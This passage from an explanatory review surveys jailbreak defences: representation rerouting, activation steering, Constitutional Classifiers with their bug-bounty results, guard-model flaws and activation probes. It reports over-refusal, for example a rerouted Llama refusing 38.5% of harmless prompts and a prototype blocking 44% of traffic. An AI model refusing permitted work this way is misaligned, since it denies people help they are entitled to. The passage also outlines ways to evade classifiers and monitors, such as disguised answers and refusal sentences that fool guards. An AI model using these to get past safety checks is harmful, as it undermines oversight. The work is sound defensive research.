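| Prompts refined by a language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prompts optimised using the weights | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
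| Answer begun with a compliant opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Numerical input optimised directly | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The comparison with adversarial training is the best evidence for the researchers' argument. The adversarially trained model did better than the rerouted one against optimised prompts, which it had been trained on, but much worse when the answer began with a compliant opening. The rerouted model was trained on neither attack and held up reasonably well against both. Rerouting also reduced refusal training's weakness, which is concentrated in an answer's first words. Part of the improvement in Mistral was easier to achieve because the original model answered more than half the harmful requests even without an attack.

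Representation rerouting barely changed general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a 10-point scale, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama 3. The adversarially trained Mistral scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, but it had otherwise received only supervised fine-tuning, so the adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

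Several of these tests used text prepared in advance: the direct requests, the jailbreaks written by people, the translations into six languages, the compliant openings and a set of prompts carried over from attacks on other models. In the remaining tests, software adjusted the attack to the target model, sometimes using the model's weights. These tests were demanding, but they followed general recipes, and none was designed specifically to undo rerouting. The low averages therefore measure resistance to the attacks of early 2024, not to an opponent who had studied the defence. Stronger attacks have since broken circuit breakers, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes in discussing earlier work.

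The method's protection also depends on which harms the training text covers. When the researchers divided their data into six categories and trained a separate model on each, every model resisted best in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. This qualifies the original argument, because a developer who need not anticipate every attack must still anticipate the kinds of harmful answer. The model may have little protection against kinds missing from the training text.

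In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) used rerouting to confine a model to set tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, and have it reject everything else. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation changed the model's activations mainly at the end of the text, while rerouting changed them throughout. The researchers suggest that this is why rerouting held up better against adversarial prompts.

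Rerouting also generalized well to kinds of requests absent from the training data. In one experiment with Mistral, it rejected 79% of these requests, compared with 28% for supervised fine-tuning. It wrongly rejected 10% of permitted requests, no more than when the model was only instructed to stay on topic. But supervised fine-tuning did better when the training data included many kinds of unwanted requests.

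### Images and actions

An attacker can manipulate a model more freely through an image than through text, because small changes to thousands of pixels can alter what the model does without changing what a person sees. Zou and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts images, on a mixture of text and image examples. They tested it on 133 harmful requests, each paired with an image, and used the model's weights to alter the images to try to make it comply.

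When the images were altered, the original model complied with 91.0% of the requests and the rerouted model with 14.3%. The researchers also tried instructing the original model to refuse harmful requests. This lowered compliance to 12.0% with unaltered images, but with altered images it was 96.2%, slightly higher than without the instruction. The rerouted model scored within half a point of the original on two tests of ordinary image tasks.

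In a third experiment, on agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, including fraud and harassment, and gave Llama 3 the functions needed to carry them out, such as sending an email. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. In the "forced" condition, the software made the model begin its reply with a function name, an option that major providers offer for legitimate uses.

| Llama-3-8B as an agent | Original | With a safety instruction | Rerouted |
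|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests carried out | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| The same, with the function call forced | 82% | 78% | 14% |
| Score on ordinary function calls | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

In the forced condition, a model has little chance to open with a refusal, and the instruction made hardly any difference. The rerouted model still carried out one request in seven, and an action can be harder to undo than text. The test also covered only single requests. An agent that works for hours can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, and none of those steps has to produce the activations that the model was trained to disrupt.

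### Refusals that the capability scores missed

Zou and colleagues found that rerouting made models refuse more harmless requests. They tested 500 English requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, excluding any marked as toxic. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. For comparison, Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

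An independent check of the published Llama model soon found a much larger effect on refusals. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke needless refusals, the original Llama 3 refused 4% of prompts and the rerouted version refused 38.5%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%, although it had refused far more of the WildChat requests than the rerouted model had.

These figures are compatible with the almost unchanged capability scores because few of the requests in the capability tests come near a dangerous subject. MT-Bench consists of tasks like writing essays and solving puzzles, and the knowledge tests are largely multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests to a chatbot resemble the prompts in OR-Bench. The number of those refused would rise from 4 to about 38, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the overall refusal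 rate. On a test with 80 questions, an increase of that size would probably affect at most one. But the people refused would include many of the nurses, security staff and crime novelists who have good reason to ask.

The training method is a plausible cause. The adapters apply to all text, so a change that moves the activations of harmful text will also tend to move those of harmless text on the same subject. Only the retain set counteracts this, and it consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. It included some borderline prompts from XSTest, but OR-Bench contains a far greater variety. The researchers applied the rerouting loss to the user's words as well as the answer, which may have made the effect depend on the subject of a request. A few months later, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly argued in *HiddenGuard* that this kind of training can shift the activations of harmless inputs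 too.

The OR-Bench result suggests that some of rerouting's reduction in attack success may resemble the effect of lowering a monitor's threshold, with the model avoiding more of everything near a dangerous subject instead of better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare defences at the same refusal rate on borderline prompts. Zou and colleagues matched their probes to the rerouted model's refusal rate, but on WildChat, where the rise in refusals was small.

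### Rerouting as a baseline in 2026

Researchers now often use rerouting as a baseline for newer defences. Their results for rerouting are less favourable than the original ones and inconsistent with each other.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) proposes strengthening a model's refusal circuit by scaling some of its weights, without further training. It compares this method with rerouting on 100 prompts optimised by computer. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, tested rerouting on similar prompts and on a mixture of 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods. The table's rates for *From Detection to Refusal* are 100% minus its published safety rates.

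| Study | Model and test | Original | Rerouted | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3, optimised prompts | 44.5% | 2.5% | |
| *From Detection to Refusal* | Llama 3, optimised prompts | 16% | 35% | 1% |
| *From Detection to Refusal* | Mistral, optimised prompts | 56% | 26% | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3, optimised prompts | 9.0% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3, mixed jailbreaks | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.2% |
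| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2, mixed jailbreaks | 21.2% | 11.2% | 4.4% |

The success rate against the original Llama 3 ranges from 9.0% to 44.5% for the same general kind of attack. The studies used different harmful requests and judges, so figures can be compared only within a study. Rerouting's effect still varied widely between studies. It removed nearly all the successful attacks in one study and about a tenth of them in Wang and colleagues' mixed test on the same model. In *From Detection to Refusal*, it made Llama 3 more vulnerable.

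That last result needs caution because *From Detection to Refusal* describes rerouting as mapping harmful inputs to a predefined refusal direction. Zou and colleagues suggested this for future work, but the method they tested has no target direction. Either the description is imprecise or the baseline was a different method.

A copy retrained with the official recipe can behave differently from the published model. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that transfer between models, compares two such versions of the rerouted Llama 3. The version published by Zou and colleagues scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.44 for the original Llama 3. The retrained version scored 0.18 below the original, in line with the slight drop that safety training usually causes. The reason the two versions differ is unknown. Both the 7.20 and the 6.44 are lower than in the 2024 tests,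 where the original model scored 8.05. For *AnchorRep*, Llama 3 graded its own answers. The independent OR-Bench check used the published model, so a retrained copy might well refuse a different share of harmless prompts.

Yunis and colleagues found rerouting much harder to tune than supervised fine-tuning. The best layers and the best value of α varied from model to model, and a very small change in the number of training steps could alter the results drastically. Adding more training examples sometimes made rerouting less effective, perhaps because training then has to push many different kinds of activation to right angles at once. They recommend supervised fine-tuning or a probe as the first choice, unless the available examples lack variety. Because rerouting is so sensitive to tuning, and researchers proposing a new defence have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline,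 it will tend to look worse in their papers than it could.

Wang and colleagues changed the approach in two ways. First, their method pulls harmful activations towards the average activations of safe answers and trains the model to write an explicit refusal, so a user should get a readable reply instead of nonsense. Second, it keeps a stock of jailbreak prompts, picks out those that the model still fails to refuse, and trains on variations of them, so that the examples follow the model's remaining weaknesses. Training changes only the 5% of connections that seem most involved in the jailbreaks and least involved in ordinary answers.

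On XSTest, Wang and colleagues' method lowered Llama 3's needless refusals from 3.2% to 1.6%, while rerouting raised them to 5.6%. The original retain set included XSTest, so if they trained their rerouting baseline on the original data, the test may understate how often a rerouted model refuses other borderline prompts. Their attack results also call for some caution, because the training data and the mixed test drew on the same collection of 50 harmful requests, though with different jailbreak templates. Their method also trains on attacks, which rerouting was distinctive for avoiding, so it is unclear whether the protection extends to new kinds of attack. On Llama 3, the improvement in the mixed test was small, from 14.8% with rerouting to 12.2%.

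### Changing activations while the model runs

A developer can also alter activations without training the model. In activation steering, software adds a list of numbers to the activations as the model runs, pushing them in a chosen direction, such as one associated with refusal. The developer can change the strength of the steering or switch it off at any time. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the steering software, just as they can run it without a probe.

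Constant steering would push harmless answers towards refusal too, so several defences first check whether to intervene. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a gate that steers the model only when a detector finds signs of harm in its activations. For one family of attack, this lowered the success rate from 98.2% to 3.3%, over 600 prompts in three repeated runs. In a further check, the attack success rate on the undefended model was 96.0% according to one judge and 78.0% according to another, and four judges agreed on only 72.8% of the prompts. All of them recorded a large fall, but the disagreement among judges is much larger than a difference of a few points between defences.

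Mei and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024. They adapted the two rerouting losses to train small adapters that produce a warning signal without changing the model's own weights. A second network uses this signal and the activations to score each token, and the system blanks out the harmful passages and keeps the rest of the answer. They report an F1 score above 0.90, which combines the share of harmful tokens found with the share of flagged tokens that are harmful. Unlike rerouting, this system gives the developer a record of what happened, because it has to select which tokens to remove.

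*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) steers the model through a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. As stronger steering made the model safer, the rate at which it answered harmless prompts, tested on about 16,000 OR-Bench prompts for each setting, fell more slowly than its fluency or its ability to follow instructions. Rerouting had the opposite effect, leaving general ability intact but causing many more refusals of borderline prompts, so general ability and refusals of harmless prompts need to be measured separately.

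Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, avoid choosing a direction. Their software watches how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, on a scale from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread. It takes the spread at the end of the prompt as a baseline. If the spread during the answer stays well above this, a control signal *C* builds up, and the software multiplies the change that one layer makes to the activations by

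ω = 1 − β*C*, but never less than −1

If β is 2, for example, a signal of 0.25 would halve the layer's contribution, and a signal of 0.75 would reverse its sign and halve its size. The signal is not specific to harm, because a harmless answer can also spread the model's attention.

Dang and colleagues tested their method on seven families of jailbreak and two sets of borderline harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attacks resisted rose from 38.1% to 97.0%, while over-refusal fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. The method slowed the model by about 6%. The best of seven earlier defences, a steering method called AdaSteer, reached 91.9% and 2.1%. Dang and colleagues' method was less effective on some other models: the share of attacks resisted rose only from 66.7% to 68.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 72.7% to 79.1% for Qwen3-14B, where over-refusal also rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The researchers did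 not include rerouting in the comparison and left adaptive attacks and attacks spread over several messages to future work.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the baseline taken from each prompt, the method still resisted 93.7% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose to 77.8%. Without the gradual build-up of the signal, it resisted 94.0% of attacks and refused 83.4% of harmless prompts. Both versions would have beaten all seven earlier defences if judged by attack success alone.

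## Constitutional Classifiers: separate models that read the prompt and the answer

Rerouting and steering change how the main model computes its answer, whereas a text classifier is a separate model that a developer can retrain without altering the one customers use. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described Anthropic's first system of this kind, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Both were language models fine-tuned to score text. They covered only weapons of mass destruction, leaving all other harms to the main model's refusal training.

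### Rules, and examples made from the rules

The system starts from a constitution, a list in ordinary English of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. In Anthropic's announcement, the example rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons. The forbidden side covers obtaining, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on their sale. The permitted side is much longer and lists dozens of harmless chemistry topics, from batteries to baking, along with everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also lists harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID. The classifiers learn to let these harmful requests through, so the main model has to refuse them by itself.

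A language model without refusal training then writes requests under each heading, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software adds variety by translating the examples, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The training data also includes ordinary harmless conversations. The developer doesn't have to collect real conversations about weapons, and can respond to a new danger by adding a rule and generating new examples.

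Adding examples made from the harmless half of the constitution improved the detection of jailbreaks by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives high scores to both. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking harmless questions, which lets more attacks through.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and classifies it once. The output classifier has a harder task because it must classify an answer that the main model is still writing. Sharma and colleagues gave it a value head, a small extra layer that uses the activations at each token to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far.

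Each training answer has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. If *p*ₖ is the score after *k* tokens, training reduces

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₖ −[ *y* log *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₖ) ]

The sum penalizes the classifier at every token where its score differs from the final label. The first term preserves the classifier's ability to predict text, and λ sets that term's weight. Because the label describes the whole answer, the classifier learns to predict from a partial answer whether the full one will be harmful. If half of the training answers with a certain opening turn out harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.5, even if the opening itself is harmless.

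In use, one high score is enough to stop the answer, and a low score afterwards cannot undo that. The researchers therefore wanted to train on the highest score so far. If the raw scores for four tokens were 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.6 would end the answer at the third token. But with a running maximum only the highest-scoring token receives any correction, which can make training unstable. So they blended the two:

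*p*ₖ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₖ + ω × max(*s*₁ … *s*ₖ)

Here *s*ₖ is the raw score. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. From then on, the classifier trains on the same quantity that will be used to stop answers.

A classifier that gave its verdict by predicting a word, as the input classifier did, was somewhat more accurate on answers too, but Sharma and colleagues kept the value head because it made streaming simpler.

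### What the user has already seen

When the output classifier flags an answer at its 300th token, the user may already have read the first 299. To measure how much harm gets through this way, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the answer at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, this visible text was already harmful. The 96.7% includes these cases, so a stricter count would move them to the 3.3% that the system never stopped.

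A developer could reduce this leak by holding text back. If the software hides the latest *k* tokens and the model writes *s* tokens per second, every word reaches the reader *k* ÷ *s* seconds late. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, the average answer had about 607 tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, holding back a whole answer of that length would make the user wait about 12 seconds before seeing any text. Holding back 50 tokens would delay the text by only one second, but would hide only the last couple of sentences before the flag. Every user would face the delay on every answer, although the classifier stops only a few. Sharma and colleagues required their design to show the first word quickly and stream the rest continuously.

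A software error during testing showed how much a delay in stopping an answer can matter. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to the error, which had let users receive up to 128 more tokens, about a fifth of an average answer, after the classifier correctly flagged the output.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains what happens when a classifier stops Claude's answer. The developer's software receives a marker that identifies the stop as a refusal and names the policy category. Refusals continue until the developer removes or rewords the turn that triggered the classifier, or clears the conversation. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text without the marker, so a company that counts markers will miss it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial answer and explains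 that customers pay for text streamed before a refusal, but pay nothing if the refusal comes before any output.

### The prototype and its human attackers

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. It invited 405 people, and 183 were active over two months. They had a description of the system's design but could attack only through prompts. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that made a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

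A language model graded the answers against checklists that the researchers had made from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five that passed, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. Participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

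The grading could reward long answers for sheer volume, and Sharma and colleagues think it greatly overstated the usefulness of many high-scoring answers. The questions also differed widely in difficulty, with only four reports succeeding on one and more than 30 on another, so a different set of ten could have produced a noticeably different result.

The bigger reservation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and the prototype resisted attacks partly because it blocked so much. The bounty showed that classifiers can withstand months of determined human effort, but not whether they can do so at a tolerable refusal rate.

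The researchers replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several versions of the system to see how much each component contributed.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference to these prompts, and most of the protection came from the input classifier. The rate is low even for the model without safeguards, probably because participants had often changed a question so much to get it past the classifiers that the answer no longer helped with the original.

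Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success would be worth to somebody who has to complete a long scientific procedure. They assumed that a person with a full answer gets a step right 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer 50% of the time. Based on the best participant, they gave the attacker full answers to 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers to the rest:

chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

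Over 50 steps, an attacker with the unguarded model would succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the guarded model, the probability would be 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, which is roughly 36,000 times lower. Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at about 100,000-fold. The reduction is this large almost entirely because of the assumptions that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins everything. Real experimenters notice failures and try again, so the estimate is best treated as an illustration, as Sharma and colleagues say.

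### A version that people could use

The second version used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, for both classifiers. It covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of harmless topics. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. One limit was a rise of at most 5 percentage points in refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that the rerouted Llama 3 often refused.

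In the main test of this version, software combined known and new jailbreak techniques into 10,000 prompts, including some designed to get around classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them without classifiers and 4.4% with classifiers. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the table partly because the researchers had thrown out prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training. More than 5,000 of the prompts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, which makes the result more convincing. But the test was static, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds on their own jailbreak collection.

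On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic reports was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for conversations about chemistry. Of 1,000 that Sharma and colleagues picked from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rise in general traffic. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the false positive rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on an easier chemistry test. Larger classifiers did better on both sets at the same rate of attack detection, so some of these errors seem to come from a small model failing to understand advanced chemistry.

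The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Prompts accounted for most of the increase. They can include documents and the earlier conversation, so the average prompt in Anthropic's sample had about 19,300 tokens, while the average answer had 607. Prompts therefore contained about 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers read.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did so using only prompts, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged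 all week, when in ordinary operation it could have investigated the accounts that kept setting them off.

### Answers that make sense only with the question

The output classifier in the first system judged each answer without seeing the prompt. Without the prompt, a sentence such as "Use twice as much of the second one, and keep it cold overnight" could come from a marinade recipe or from instructions for something much more harmful. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by getting the model to write answers whose meaning depended on the prompt.

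Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen the problem. They trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to arrange a disguised answer, whatever the subject. This made the two classifiers depend on each other, because the output classifier lacked the information to correct the mistake if the input classifier missed such a prompt. The pair could then provide only a single layer of defence.

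Evasion of this general kind has a price for the attacker, since a model that has to answer in an awkward way thinks less well. Cunningham and colleagues measured the price by applying two evasive attacks to harmless science questions from GPQA. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under one attack it managed 32.3%, and under the other 49%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack thus left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second with about half. An attacker who wants accurate instructions for a difficult procedure would get much worse ones. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that somebody could find another that does less damage. (Neither of the two relied on answers that only the prompt could explain, so the cost of that particular disguise is unknown.)

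Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which judges each batch of the answer together with the prompt. It needed no new training method. They ran their standard input classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the growing conversation, and stored the calculations for the prompt so that the classifier didn't have to reread it for every batch. The exchange classifier replaced both older classifiers, although a developer could also run it alongside an output classifier.

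### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying people to attack each one. They set both to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the published counts.

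| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| 95% range for that rate | 10.0 to 32.0 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals in the first week of public use | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative cost | 100 | 150 |

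The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up rarely and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The older system's count of 13 is then compatible with a true average anywhere from 6.9 to 22.2, and the exchange classifier's count of 2 with one from 0.2 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives the ranges in the table, and the older system's range lies almost entirely inside the exchange classifier's.

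Two ranges can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct comparison is fairer. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break, we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It would still have two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the queries were not independent. One skilled participant may account for several vulnerabilities, and may have joined only one of the campaigns.

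The exchange classifier also protected a different model, Claude Opus 4, while the older pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since earlier results suggested that the classifiers determine most of a system's resistance. But a more capable model may give better answers to awkwardly disguised requests, which would make the exchange classifier look worse than it is, while a model that refuses more often would make it look better.

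Other evidence makes it likely that the exchange classifier is better, though the vulnerability counts can't establish by how much. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours to find, by its finder's own account, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the older system. The refusal rate fell too, so the new design did not become more resistant by blocking more. The exchange classifier also has information that the output classifier lacked, which is a clear reason to expect an improvement.

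The extra compute came from using a Haiku-sized model to read the answers, where the older system used a smaller one. If the older pair of classifiers added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model, as the January 2025 version did, an exchange classifier would add about 36%. Anthropic later reduced this by first running a check that needs less compute.

### When a guard model mistakes a refusal for safety

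A classifier that sees the whole exchange can still misclassify it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, ready-made text classifiers that developers can add to their own products. These models judge an answer together with its prompt, so they are exchange classifiers too. The researchers took harmful answers from a standard test set and added a one-sentence refusal to each, leaving the harmful content in place. They then counted the answers that a guard had flagged without the refusal but passed as harmless with it.

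As a control, they did the same with neutral sentences. The table shows the share of all 282 harmful answers for which at least one of three sentences, added at the start, changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Refusal sentence | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
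| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because it had flagged only 67.4% of the harmful answers to begin with. The refusal sentences made it miss more than half of the ones it had flagged.

Feng and colleagues trace the error to the training data. WildGuard's data contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's data, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) were labeled "harmful". Guards trained on such examples can score well by judging any answer that contains a refusal to be safe. Qi and colleagues found a similar shortcut in refusal training, but its effect on a chat model was concentrated in the first words of the answer, whereas a refusal anywhere in the answer could mislead a guard.

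The two Nemotron guards learned from a wider range of safe answers, including explanations of a danger and offers of other help, and refusal sentences affected them barely more than neutral sentences did. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is undisclosed, also made the error, at rates between 6.0% and 18.1%. In families with two sizes, the smaller model was usually more vulnerable, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average. This matters because small classifiers are the cheapest for a developer to run on all traffic.

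Feng and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic filtered refusals out of its synthetic data, which may have weakened the false association, or may have left the classifiers with few training examples of answers that mix refusal and harm.

The researchers repaired the guards without retraining them. They searched each model for the attention heads and neurons that carried the shortcut, then permanently switched them off. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons. Across seven guards, excluding the two Nemotron models, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while overall accuracy at recognising harmful answers barely changed. The repair also reduced failures on a second test set and, in nearly every case, when the refusal came later in the answer. It worked least well on GuardReasoner-1B, which still passed 11.7% of the harmful answers after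 a refusal sentence was added.

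## Research probes: reading harm from the model's activations

A text classifier has to process the whole conversation itself, which accounts for most of its computation. A probe reuses activations the main model has already computed and needs only one short step to turn them into a score.

### From labelled conversations to a score

To build a probe, researchers label a set of conversations, for example 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They run the conversations through the model and save the activations at one layer. They then train a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each number in a token's activations, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products to get a score for each token, and averages over the *S* tokens:

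probe output = σ( (1/*S*) × Σₛ θ · *a*ₛ )

Here *a*ₛ is the list of activations for token *s*, and σ is again the logistic function, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to bring the outputs close to the labels. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and a token's score measures how far its activations extend along it.

Suppose there were only two activations per token, θ was (2, −1), and a three-token conversation had activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The token scores would be 2, −1 and 5, which average 2 and give an output of 0.88. A threshold of 0.9 would let the conversation through.

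McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several ways of combining the token scores. The attention probe, which did best on development data, learns a second list of weights that sets how much each token counts. In a message about money laundering, for instance, "money" and "launder" had high scores and also counted heavily. The attention probe was only slightly better than the plain average. A probe that read just the last token did consistently badly, probably because the judgement often depends on the whole conversation.

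The researchers estimate that the attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison excludes the computation that produces the activations, so it is reasonable only for a developer who already runs the monitored model.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

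McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where what the model says or does could have substantial real-world consequences, rather than harmful requests specifically. A patient asking about a dangerous symptom and somebody planning a fraud both count. A flag from this probe is therefore a reason to look more closely, and blocking everything it flags would cut off many of the people who most need help.

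The training data was entirely synthetic. GPT-4o wrote pairs of similar situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then messages that somebody in each situation might write, in four languages and a range of tones and lengths. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages with middling ratings and those whose labels were predictable from word counts, which left about 8,000. They trained the probe on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers.

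The researchers tested it on 6,461 examples from six existing datasets. The examples included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Five of the datasets came from people, and one, about the use of software tools, was synthetic. GPT-4o again labelled the examples, and the researchers checked a subset of the labels by hand.

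The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = *P*(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ *P*(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. The attention probe averaged 0.916 over the six test sets, so it scored a high-stakes example above a low-stakes one about 92% of the time. Probes on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, averaged 0.887 and 0.913.

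The study compared the probe with language models from the Llama and Gemma families, either prompted to classify the text or fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probe beat those with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. The best monitor was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to judge the conversation. The study reports this monitor's average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's.

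At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes examples and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither the probe nor most of the other monitors could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, set to flag 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations, and checking the results with a model that uses more compute. In one such combination, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read only the 40% of conversations with the least certain probe scores, and the pair did as well as the larger monitor did when it read every conversation.

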